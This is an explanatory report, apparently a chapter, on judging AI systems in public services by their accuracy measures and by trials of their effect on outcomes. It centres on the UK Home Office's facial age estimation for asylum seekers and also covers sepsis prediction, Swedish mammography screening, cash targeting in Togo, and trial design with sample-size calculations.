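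The framework also lists conditions under which an organisation should pause, redesign or stop if it cannot resolve the problem. One is that people have no clear way to challenge an error. Another is that the main reason for using AI is cost pressure or a donor's expectations rather than evidence of better outcomes. A third is that the system would significantly affect people who have little ability to refuse, for example because they depend on aid. On a strict reading, this third condition covers most of Tier 3, including the food scanner, unless the agency also offers an alternative like the paper card at the next table. But an agency could decide that a complaints line is enough, and for now no outside auditor would check that decision.

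## What accuracy figures show: the case of facial age estimation

The SAFE AI framework requires organisations to test any system that affects people's access to aid, but each organisation chooses its own tests and pass marks. The UK Home Office has similar freedom with facial age estimation, software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. The Home Office has tried several versions on millions of images, and journalists have worked out error rates for its chosen supplier's software. However, the most widely quoted accuracy figure does not show how often the software mistakes children for adults, and most of the test photographs are unlike those that officers take at the border.

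### The decision the software would inform

The minister Angela Eagle announced the plan in July 2025 in the Home Office's *Age assessment checks* (2025), a statement to Parliament. She expected facial age estimation to be the most cost-effective method available, quicker and much cheaper than bone X-rays or MRI scans. Subject to further tests, she thought it could be fully in use during 2026. The department now intends to test it throughout 2026 and start using it at the border in 2027, and that was still the timetable when Jha described the plan in early November. Cognitec, a German company, is supplying the software under a £322,000 contract. The Independent's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* (2026) reports no known cases of any country using the technology on migrants.

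According to the Home Office's public guide *Facial age estimation* (2026), officers would use the software only when they doubt someone's age. In those cases they make an initial age decision, often soon after the person has come ashore from a small boat. They must treat the person as a child and send him to a local authority unless two officers find him "significantly over 18". Social workers there often carry out a longer assessment, called "Merton-compliant" after a court case involving the London borough of Merton.

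This arrangement makes the two mistakes unequal. If officers treat an adult as a child, which is an inclusion error (granting protection to someone not entitled to it), social workers will probably examine the case and may correct it. Meanwhile, he may be living or studying with children, which is a real risk to them. If officers treat a child as an adult, which is an exclusion error, nobody automatically reviews the case. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* points out that, besides the losses already described, the child may have to share a bedroom with adults he doesn't know and may face forced removal. Jha adds that the child loses the consideration that officials should give to forms of persecution specific to children.

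### Why an average error cannot identify a child

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error. Testers run the software on people whose ages they know, note how many years each estimate is off, ignore whether it is too high or too low, and take the average. For n people with true ages a₁ to aₙ and estimates e₁ to eₙ, the mean absolute error is

(|e₁ − a₁| + … + |eₙ − aₙ|) / n.

The Home Office reports that the lowest average error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in more recent tests, and that even the top systems are off by around 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. That is a large error when the decision is whether someone is 17 or 18, though even a smaller average would not settle whether the systems are accurate enough for this decision.

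Suppose three programs each estimate the ages of four 17-year-olds. The first puts all four at 15, the second puts all four at 19, and the third puts two at 15 and two at 19. All three have a mean absolute error of two years. If officials count everyone with an estimate of 18 or over as an adult, they will misclassify none of the children using the first program, all four using the second, and two using the third.

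The same thing happens with real software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that developers submit, using about 11 million official photographs. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, call mean absolute error "not an appropriate metric" for checking whether someone is over an age limit, because it hides how many estimates are far too high. In their results, updated to August 2025, one algorithm from Cognitec and one from the Czech Technical University in Prague were both off by an average of 2.5 years on immigration-office photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds. Yet the Cognitec algorithm put 2.7% of 17-year-olds at 25 or over, and the Czech one put 6.4% there. An algorithm from Incode had a larger average error, 3.0 years, but put 4.7% of 17-year-olds at 25 or over, fewer than the Czech one.

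A better measure for the border is the share of children whom the software classes as adults, which NIST calls the false positive rate. This rate alone does not give an officer the probability that a person classed as an adult is a child, because that also depends on how many of the people he photographs are children. Suppose the software classes 40% of children and 90% of adults as adults. If officers use it on 50 children and 50 adults, it will class 20 of the children and 45 of the adults as adults, so 31% of its "adult" results will be wrong. If they use the same software on 80 children and 20 adults, it will class 32 children and 18 adults as adults, so 64% of those results will be wrong.

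### Test photographs and border photographs

The Home Office refused to release its test results under freedom of information law, saying it needed a "safe space" for debate. Somebody then leaked the report, dated April 2025, to the journalists. According to Lighthouse Reports, civil servants had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly photographs from visa and residence permit applications. The images included only about 500 people photographed when officials first encountered them, which is when the software would be used.

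This imbalance is understandable, because testers need people whose true ages they know, and the software is meant for people whose ages nobody can document. But error rates estimated from a sample of 500 are imprecise for particular groups. If the software misjudged 20% of the people tested, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way for the whole sample, and about 11 points for a subgroup of 50, such as girls from one region.

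The leaked report mostly discusses the best-performing of the seven suppliers that the Home Office tested, without identifying it. Cognitec was one of the seven, but it may not have been the best. On average, the best performer's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. The Independent reports that for one in 20 people aged seventeen and a half, the estimate fell outside the range from 14 to 22.5. The middle of that range is 18.25, so if the estimates were spread evenly around it, the software put more than half of these children at 18 or over.

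The errors were largest for people from Sub-Saharan Africa. The average error for males from the region was double that for other groups, and for girls under 18 it was 4.6 years. Lighthouse Reports notes that an error of this size could classify a 14-year-old girl as an adult. An average error doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, but the concern is reasonable because this software tended to overestimate the ages of minors. In 2025, 2,331 people from Sub-Saharan Africa had their ages assessed, 36% of the total and more than from any other region. A single average across 2.5 million visa and permit photographs would therefore understate the software's errors for the people most likely to face it.

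The first-encounter photographs were "routinely worse" than photographs of the same people taken months later. The civil servants also suspected that stress and hard travel make people look older, but they could not tell how much of the error came from this rather than from the photographs. A coalition of children's charities raises the same concern about hunger, illness and trauma, according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*. The Home Office could learn more by photographing each new arrival twice on the same day, once with the usual equipment and once with a good camera and proper lighting. If the better photograph removed most of the error, the department could buy better cameras. If it didn't, better cameras would not help, because the problem would be in how the software estimates age from exhausted faces.

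The best public evidence on Cognitec comes from the algorithm it submitted to NIST in April 2026. Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers behind NIST's published charts and calculated the algorithm's error rates for 16-year-olds. The algorithm classed more than a third of them as adults in well-lit photographs with plain backgrounds from US immigration offices, and more than two-thirds in photographs that US border officers took with webcams.

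Poorer photographs can have such a large effect because the estimates for many 16-year-olds are already close to 18. Suppose the estimates average 17, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. About 34% of the children would then have estimates of 18 or over. If poor lighting added two years to every estimate, that share would rise to 66%. By comparison, the mean absolute error of Cognitec's earlier algorithm among 18- to 24-year-olds rose by a seemingly small amount, from 2.5 years on the office photographs to 3.1 on the border ones.

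The American border photographs often have poor lighting and heads turned at an angle (NIST, 2026), but even they may be better than photographs taken on an English beach or in a processing centre, because they show travellers cooperating with an officer at a desk. NIST's regional groups are also an imperfect match for the people who cross in small boats. More of those people come from Eritrea and Sudan than from any other country, but NIST's East African group includes Sudan and not Eritrea. The journalists' starkest findings concern West Africans. The algorithm classed more than half of them as adults at 16, compared with less than a quarter of Eastern Europeans.

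NIST also tested a broad mix of 16-year-olds, whereas officers would use the software only on young people whose claimed age they already doubt, often because they look older. A boy with a beard and a lined forehead is more likely than other boys to be checked, and his face may mislead the software for the same reason it misled the officer. The error rate could therefore be higher for children whose age is in dispute than for children in general, even if the photographs were equally good.

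### Choosing a cutoff

The two-thirds figure applies if officials count everyone estimated to be 18 or over as an adult. They could choose a higher cutoff, known as a challenge age. Shops that sell alcohol often use 25, so a customer whom the software estimates to be 23 has to show identification. An immigration service could treat everyone estimated to be under 25 as a possible child.

The table uses invented numbers to show how many errors different cutoffs would produce per 10,000 people of each kind. It assumes that estimates for 16-year-olds average 16 in group A and 18 in group B, that estimates for 20-year-olds average 21, and that each set of estimates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years.

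| Cutoff | 16-year-olds in group A classed as adults | 16-year-olds in group B classed as adults | Ratio, B to A | 20-year-olds classed as children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2,119 | 5,000 | 2.4 | 1,151 |
| 20 | 548 | 2,119 | 3.9 | 3,446 |
| 22 | 82 | 548 | 6.7 | 6,554 |
| 24 | 7 | 82 | 12 | 8,849 |

Raising the cutoff from 18 to 24 protects nearly all the children in both groups, but it also classes most of the 20-year-olds as children. It also increases the ratio between the two groups' error rates for children. The further the cutoff is above a group's average estimate, the larger the share of the remaining errors that each increase removes. Group A's average is two years lower than group B's, so each increase removes a larger share of group A's errors. The real data follow the same pattern. Lighthouse Reports found that 16-year-old West Africans were more than twice as likely as 16-year-old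 Eastern Europeans to be classed as adults by Cognitec's algorithm with a cutoff of 18, and more than ten times as likely with a cutoff of 24.

Raising the cutoff from 18 to 24 reduces the share of group B children classed as adults from half to fewer than one in a hundred. Those children are better off at 24, so the lower cutoff is not fairer, even though the ratio between the groups' error rates is smaller there. The ratio still matters, because if a ministry reported only the total number of errors, a problem that affected almost nobody outside one group could look small enough to ignore. If the groups are the same size, group B accounts for 70% of the misclassified children at a cutoff of 18 and 92% at 24.

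The best cutoff depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose the software assesses 5,000 children from each group and 10,000 of the 20-year-olds. If the ministry counts an exclusion error and an inclusion error as equally harmful, 18 is the best of the four cutoffs. If it counts an exclusion error as three times as harmful, the best cutoff is 20, and at nine times it is 24. An engineer who picks the cutoff therefore makes the kind of moral choice that Douglas found in the counting of rat tumours.

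Results for Cognitec's earlier algorithm suggest how much a high cutoff could help. On the office photographs, Hanaoka and colleagues found that it judged only 1.6% of 16-year-olds and 2.7% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over, averaged across groups. But among 17-year-olds, the rate was zero for Eastern European boys, about 4% for West African boys and about 8% for East African girls. The rate for 14-year-olds was only 0.3%, so a test with many younger children would make the software look better than it would be at the border, where disputes mostly concern older teenagers.

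A high cutoff has more serious consequences in asylum cases than in shops. A 23-year-old in a supermarket can show a driving licence in a few seconds, but an asylum seeker of the same age without papers would go to a local authority for an assessment by social workers, and might live among children in the meantime. The civil servants who tested the software warned that a cutoff of 25 would class a "large" number of adults as minors. A ministry that wants to catch adults posing as children therefore has a reason to set the cutoff lower than a shop would. The Home Office acknowledges that the software could include a margin of error like the one officers already allow, but it has not announced a cutoff or committed to having one.

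### What officers achieve without the software

The software can be worth using even if it makes mistakes, since officers make them too. Its error rate should be compared with that of officers working without it, but nobody has measured that rate well.

The Independent Chief Inspector's figure of 76% (22 children among 29 people treated as adults) is probably higher than the overall rate, because people tend to challenge decisions that look wrong and obvious adults seldom get a second assessment. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 29 cases. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 88%.

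POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, gives a figure with a broader base. Official statistics count 6,400 cases in the year to March 2026, and officers initially assessed 43% of the people as adults. Of those they deemed adults between July and December 2025, 17% were later found to be children. This figure is probably too low, because it leaves out children who never managed to challenge the decision and those whose reassessments were unfinished. If the later assessments are right and the two periods are comparable, the share of children among those whom officers treat as adults is probably between 17% and 76%, which is a very wide range for a baseline.

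Later assessments can also be wrong, since social workers have no exact method either. But whatever the error rate, the number of children involved is large. The Independent's *Home Office wrongly assesses hundreds of migrant children as adults* (2026) reports that the Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity, found that at least 755 children went into adult accommodation in 2025 after border officers judged them to be adults.

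The officers' 17% and the software's two-thirds are not directly comparable, because the 17% is a share of the people whom officers treated as adults, while the two-thirds is a share of 16-year-olds. Comparing them requires converting the 17% into a share of children. Suppose officers decide 1,000 cases, treat 430 people as adults and are wrong about 73 of them, or 17%. If 500 of the 570 people they treat as children really are children, the officers have misjudged 73 children out of 573, or 13%. If instead 76% of the 430 were children, the officers have misjudged 327 out of 827, or 40%.

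On these assumptions, a cutoff of 18 on border photographs would be worse than the officers even at 40%. A cutoff of 25 on good photographs might be much better than the officers even at 13%, though it would also send many young adults to children's services. Whether the software is more accurate than officers therefore depends on a cutoff that the Home Office has not announced. To find out, the department would have to run the software on disputed cases without showing officers the results, record what the officers decided, and compare both with ages established later from documents or full assessments.

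Better-trained officers might set a higher baseline. The Chief Inspector found the present process inconsistent, with weak training, according to EIN.

### The official defence and the missing pass mark

The Home Office's main reply to its critics is that the software will not decide anything. The department told Lighthouse Reports that it will not "replace or overrule human judgement". Officers will consider the estimate alongside appearance, demeanour and any views from social workers. In uncertain cases, they will continue to treat people as children until a further assessment. The Home Office also argues that the software lets officers check their own judgement against an estimate whose limits are known.

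This is a fair answer to the objection that a machine would sort arrivals by itself. It also means that the error rates above do not predict how many children would end up in adult accommodation, because an officer could disregard a bad estimate. But a bad estimate could also change the mind of an officer who was leaning towards the right answer, and only a test of officers working with and without the software could show which happens more often. The estimate's limits are known for visa applicants but not really for the faces and photographs in question, and the department's own civil servants could not explain the errors on the first-encounter photographs.

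Cognitec says that every algorithm NIST has tested performs differently across groups, that image quality is often involved, and that its own algorithms show little bias compared with others of similar accuracy. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and gaps between groups were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026. An objection based only on today's error rates could therefore become outdated, but the improvements would still need testing on the people the Home Office wants to use the software on.

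The department has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to carry out an independent review of the reports of its tests and trials. In July 2025, days before announcing the plan, the department disbanded the panel of scientists that had advised it on age assessment. One former member, the medical statistician Tim Cole, told The Independent that the technology was "hideously inaccurate" and that the department had turned down his offer to review its test statistically. Another, the forensic geneticist Denise Syndercombe-Court, said she had no objection to the technology if it was fair and proportionate, but had seen no evidence that it was. The Home Office replied that facial age estimation called for different expertise. The laboratory is well qualified to judge whether the tests were sound, but it can only review what the department gives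 it.

Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls for the plan to be scrapped. Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood*, a campaign page from October, accuses the Home Secretary of refusing to publish the official impact assessments.

The Home Office does not appear to have published a pass mark. Its guide defines the error rates in detail but sets no maximum for any of them, and POST lists "how much accuracy is sufficient" as a question for Parliament. A limit on average error would be of little use, for the reasons given earlier. A useful pass mark would limit the share of 16- and 17-year-olds whom the software classes as adults, at the cutoff officers will use and on photographs taken at first encounter. The limit would apply to each major group separately. It would also have to be set before the results arrive. Otherwise, if the National Physical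 Laboratory confirmed that the software misclassifies 10% of children, ministers could then decide that 10% was good enough.

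## From accurate predictions to better outcomes: how effects are tested

Even if facial age estimation software met a strict accuracy standard set by the Home Office, it would keep more children out of adult accommodation only if it led officers to make better decisions. Accurate software can make no difference if officers ignore it, and it can do harm if they trust it when it is wrong.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

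From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated how likely each public middle school pupil was to finish high school on time. Its software used more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores and family income, and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. Schools could look up the results and decide whom to help.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions with what happened to about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The software's AUC, a common measure of ranking accuracy, was 0.80. If one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not were picked at random, the software would rank them correctly 80% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

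To test whether the high-risk label helped, the researchers compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. These pupils were nearly alike, but some got the high-risk label and others the moderate one. Comparing all high-risk pupils with the rest would have been misleading, because the rest were more likely to graduate anyway. Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff, the high-risk label seemed to raise on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points. However, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12.

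A real gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles, so the study does not prove that the scores were useless. But after nearly a decade of data, nobody could say with confidence that they had helped. Perdomo and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence and no improvement in the other outcomes.

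Part of the difficulty is that the state did not tell schools what to do with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state also never systematically collected data on what schools did. If a high-risk pupil dropped out, the school might have ignored the score or provided a tutor who made no difference.

The scores may also have added little to what officials already knew. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that the state could have chosen pupils for help just as well using only information about their schools and districts.

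Even when individual predictions are useful, an agency may help more people by spending the money elsewhere. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares improving predictions with expanding the capacity to check people. In its simplest model, an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population but can examine only 20% of the population. With software that explains a quarter of the variation in people's welfare, it finds about 44% of the worst-off group. It would find about 54% if better software explained 45% of the variation, or about 69% if it kept the old software and examined 40% of the population. Which option is better value depends on what each costs.

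In the model, examining someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for tutoring or job advice but not for fraud investigations, where checking twice as many claimants puts many more honest people under suspicion.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released a model that calculated each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that an independent check in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63. The model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that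 other checks found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that comes after the order gives her no new information.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals could adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. By August 2025, while this first external test at several centres was still under way, 731 hospitals were already using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

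The new version's results also varied between hospitals. When the researchers set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That level was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's alert level could therefore miss many patients or give its nurses too many false alarms. A benefits office that buys a fraud score tested on another country's claimants takes a similar risk.

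Wong and colleagues measured how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether the alerts saved lives. Once a model is in use, even its accuracy becomes harder to measure. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered certain tests and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct whether or not the patient was infected.

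### Testing AI on outcomes: breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of that work. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the scores and, for the riskier examinations, marks on suspicious areas. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to this procedure or to the usual two readers.

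The investigators planned a safety check for when 80,000 women had enrolled, and decided in advance that radiologists using AI had to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that these radiologists found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for the usual method, so the trial continued. With AI, the number of readings fell by 44%.

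The number of cancers found at screening is still a surrogate measure, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These tend to be more dangerous, and some are cancers that the radiologists overlooked. Before the trial, the investigators decided to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers.

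Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the result for 105,915 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cases compared with 93. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below the limit of 1.2, so the AI procedure passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

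This trial is much stronger evidence than an accuracy test on stored images, because it compared radiologists using AI with the procedure Sweden actually used and measured something that matters to patients. However, sixteen radiologists at one centre read all the images, and most were experienced, so a clinic with newer staff might get different results. Still, a government considering AI for breast screening now has a good estimate of what will happen to the women screened. No ministry has comparable evidence for fraud scores or age estimation.

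### Cash in Togo, and the choice of comparison

In 2020, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people in rural areas during the pandemic, but it had no register showing who was poor. Researchers surveyed a sample of mobile phone users and trained software to estimate poverty from phone records. The government had enough money to pay 29% of the people in the country's 100 poorest cantons, its smallest administrative districts.

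In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) calculated how many of the poorest 29% each selection method would have missed in the rural programme and in a hypothetical national one.

| Method of selection | Missed, rural programme | Missed, national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
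| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People in the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Formula based on a full household survey | No data | 37% |

Although high, the exclusion error rate of 53% was the best the government could achieve in the rural programme, because it had no full household survey and no time to run one. In a country with a good, recent register, the same software would probably be the worse choice. The last row somewhat overstates how well the survey formula performs, because the formula also becomes less accurate as the survey ages.

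The rural figures also have weaknesses. They cover only people who used mobile phones, so they leave out the poor people whom a phone-based programme could never reach. The rural survey did not measure consumption directly, so the researchers judged each method against a formula that captured about 48% of the variation in consumption. When the phone data or the model was about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10% to 14%, which would remove nearly all of the advantage over choosing by district.

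The programme also included a randomised trial. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports that 27,673 people received monthly payments straight away, while 21,410 waited until June 2021 for the same total. Those who waited did not know that any money was coming. Those paid early had slightly better food security (by 0.06 standard deviations) and mental health (by 0.07).

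This trial tested the effect of the cash payments and does not prove that the software worked. The software had already used phone data to choose everyone in both groups, so the trial provides no evidence about the poor people whom the software passed over. To test the software, the government would have had to select recipients by phone data in some randomly chosen districts and by another method in others, then compare how poor people fared in the two sets of districts.

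The researchers also tried to measure the benefits of the cash using phone records instead of surveys, but the estimates differed considerably from the survey results. An agency that used phone records both to choose recipients and to monitor their welfare could therefore miss real changes in their lives.

A later study in Bangladesh, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), adds cost to the comparison. According to an earlier version of the paper, researchers had to find the 22,000 poorest of 106,000 households for payments of $300. Survey-based formulas were the most accurate method, but surveying every household uses up money that could go to recipients. Phone data can therefore do more good when the budget is small and there are many households to screen. The paper estimates that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' programmes.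 An agency that cites this work to defend its own software has to show that its programme is one of these programmes.

### AI summaries in asylum decisions

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two AI tools on real asylum cases between May and December 2024. One tool summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches official guidance about the applicant's country and summarises what it finds.

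Caseworkers with the interview summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, and those with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. These savings are useful in a system with long queues, and the evaluation had a comparison group, which many pilots lack. But the department picked the units because they were available, and it doesn't report assigning caseworkers to groups at random. The caseworkers also logged their own times.

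Before the summaries reached caseworkers, specialists checked every one and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore measured the effect of only the summaries that passed. If the Home Office dropped this check, caseworkers would also see the faulty summaries, and the pilot did not test how they would use those. Keeping the check would mean subtracting the specialists' time from the 23 minutes saved. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

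The department's internal reviewers examined a sample of decisions from each group and found that a similar proportion met their quality standards. However, the evaluation does not report the sample size or the proportions, so readers cannot tell how large a difference it could have missed. It also does not compare the decisions with the results of later appeals or an independent reassessment. It therefore does not establish whether the tools changed how often the Home Office wrongly refuses people who need protection. The department itself called for a full, larger-scale evaluation after deployment.

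*AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, calls for an independent investigation by the Chief Inspector's office, remedies for the applicants affected, and public consultation before any further use.

### Do officials follow the advice?

The government defends the summaries in much the same way as age estimation. The Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, said that caseworkers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and that it only helps them work. According to EIN, a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group disputes how reassuring this is, arguing that both tools write new text for the caseworker to consider rather than merely indexing the original. If a summary leaves out the one threat that would have qualified someone for asylum, the caseworker can decide the claim without ever considering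 it.

The Home Office explored this risk by interviewing 11 users of the summaries. None thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people are often unaware of what influences them, and experiments can reveal effects that interviews miss. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

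Officials can also ignore good advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that officials may disregard predictions designed around priorities they don't share. Megan Stevenson had studied such a case in Kentucky, which made judges consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Releases rose only slightly, and the judges gradually returned towards their old habits.

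An agency can test for both problems without endangering anyone by using closed cases whose correct outcomes it knows. It could give caseworkers old asylum files, some with accurate summaries, some with faulty ones and some with none, and compare their decisions. Staff may be more careful when they know they are in an experiment, so the test is likely to understate how much they rely on the software in a busy week. In real use, an agency can ask staff to record their own judgement before they see the output. Similarly, the Swedish radiologists read each image first without the software's marks and then with them, although they could see the overall risk score from the start.

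### Shadow mode

The first test on live cases can be in shadow mode, with nobody acting on the output. This happened almost by accident with the Epic model. When the four health systems switched their alerts to the second version, the first kept calculating scores in the background, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients.

Running software in shadow mode shows how accurate it is on the agency's own cases, with its own cameras and records, and whether it fails more often for some groups. The main risk is to privacy, since the software still needs people's faces or files, and a data leak during a test is as dangerous for a refugee as one during real use.

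An agency can test the software's predictions only if it can find out whether they were right. A hospital learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but a benefits office learns whether a claimant committed fraud only if it investigates. If it investigates only the people its staff already suspect, it will never learn how accurate the software is for everyone else. To learn that, it would also have to investigate a random sample of claimants. This burdens those claimants, so the agency should provide safeguards, such as continuing their payments during the investigation.

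As a step between shadow mode and full use, staff can review each output before it affects anyone. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation that runs information services for people in crises, needed staff to check replies from its early AI systems before sending them. The systems met the organisation's quality standards about 75% of the time and made staff nearly 70% more productive. A test like this shows how much human review is needed, but not how well staff will keep reviewing once they are used to the system.

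### Random assignment of cases or officers

To find out how the software affects people's lives, an agency has to let it influence some decisions and compare the results with those of decisions made without it. The simplest way is to randomise cases. When a claim arrives, a computer randomly assigns it to be handled with or without the software's summary. Each caseworker handles both kinds of case, so differences between strict and lenient caseworkers largely cancel out.

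Caseworkers may carry habits from one kind of case to the other. An officer who has seen hundreds of age estimates may start to judge faces as the software does, even when it is switched off. This would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect, good or bad. The agency can avoid this by randomising officers or whole offices, so that some use the software for all their cases and others never do. The arithmetic below shows why that requires many more cases.

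In either version, the people whose cases go through the software bear the risk of its errors, while the other group bears the risk of errors in the existing process. The agency should therefore run such a trial only after shadow mode has ruled out gross failures. The trial also needs a stopping rule, such as the minimum detection rate in the Swedish trial, and someone independent to monitor the results.

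### Rollout in random order

An agency that has decided to introduce a system everywhere can still learn something if it starts at different sites at different times and chooses the order at random. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. With three asylum offices, it might look like this:

| Office | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Without | With | With | With |
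| B | Without | Without | With | With |
| C | Without | Without | Without | With |

In months 4 to 6, office A can be compared with offices B and C, which do not yet have the software. Comparing office A only with itself before and after month 3 would not separate the software's effect from any changes in applicants or policies at the same time. A real trial would need far more than three offices, because with so few, one unusual office could determine the result.

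A stepped rollout appeals to managers because every office eventually gets the system and few agencies can train all their staff at once. It is also the riskiest design for the people affected, since by the end the software influences every case. If wrongful refusals are discovered only on appeal a year later, the rollout will be complete before anyone knows the result. An agency can prevent this by leaving enough time between steps and making each step depend on the results of the one before. For a system that might do serious harm, it would be safer to keep some offices without the software until the results are known.

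### How many cases it takes

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 2% of claims. It is willing to adopt software that saves time, provided that a trial can rule out a rise in wrongful refusals to 3%. Let p be the present rate, 0.02, and d the largest rise the office would tolerate, 0.01. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d².

The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the office is prepared to be wrong. If it accepts a 5% chance of clearing software that really does raise the rate to 3%, z₁ is 1.645. If it wants an 80% chance of clearing software that makes no difference, which statisticians call 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. Then

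n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400.

The trial needs about 2,400 cases with the software and 2,400 without it. If the office wanted to rule out a rise of half a point instead, d would be half as large and the trial would need four times as many cases.

These figures apply if the office randomises individual cases. If it randomises caseworkers, two cases decided by the same person tell it less than two decided by different people, because a harsh caseworker tends to be harsh in both. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike such cases are. With m cases per caseworker, the office has to multiply the sample by

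1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each caseworker decides 50 cases and ρ is 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. The trial then needs about 4,800 cases in each group, which means 96 caseworkers with the software and 96 without. Having a few caseworkers decide thousands of cases each would not work, because one caseworker's cases never provide more information than 1/ρ, or 50, independent cases. The trial needs at least 49 caseworkers in each group, however many cases each of them decides.

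Small pilots cannot reliably detect rare harm because the results vary too much by chance. Suppose a pilot has 200 cases in each group and the software raises wrongful refusals from 2% to 3%. On average, there will be 4 wrongful refusals without the software and 6 with it. But about 3 in 10 such pilots would find no more wrongful refusals with the software than without it, and managers could then truthfully report no increase.

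The Home Office logged 334 cases with interview summaries and 95 without. Even if reviewers had checked every case perfectly and all caseworkers had been alike, the pilot would have had only about a 1 in 7 chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 3%. It would have had an 80% chance only if the rate had risen to around 7%. The pilot was large enough to measure a saving of 23 minutes because every case provides information about time, while only a few provide information about wrongful refusals.

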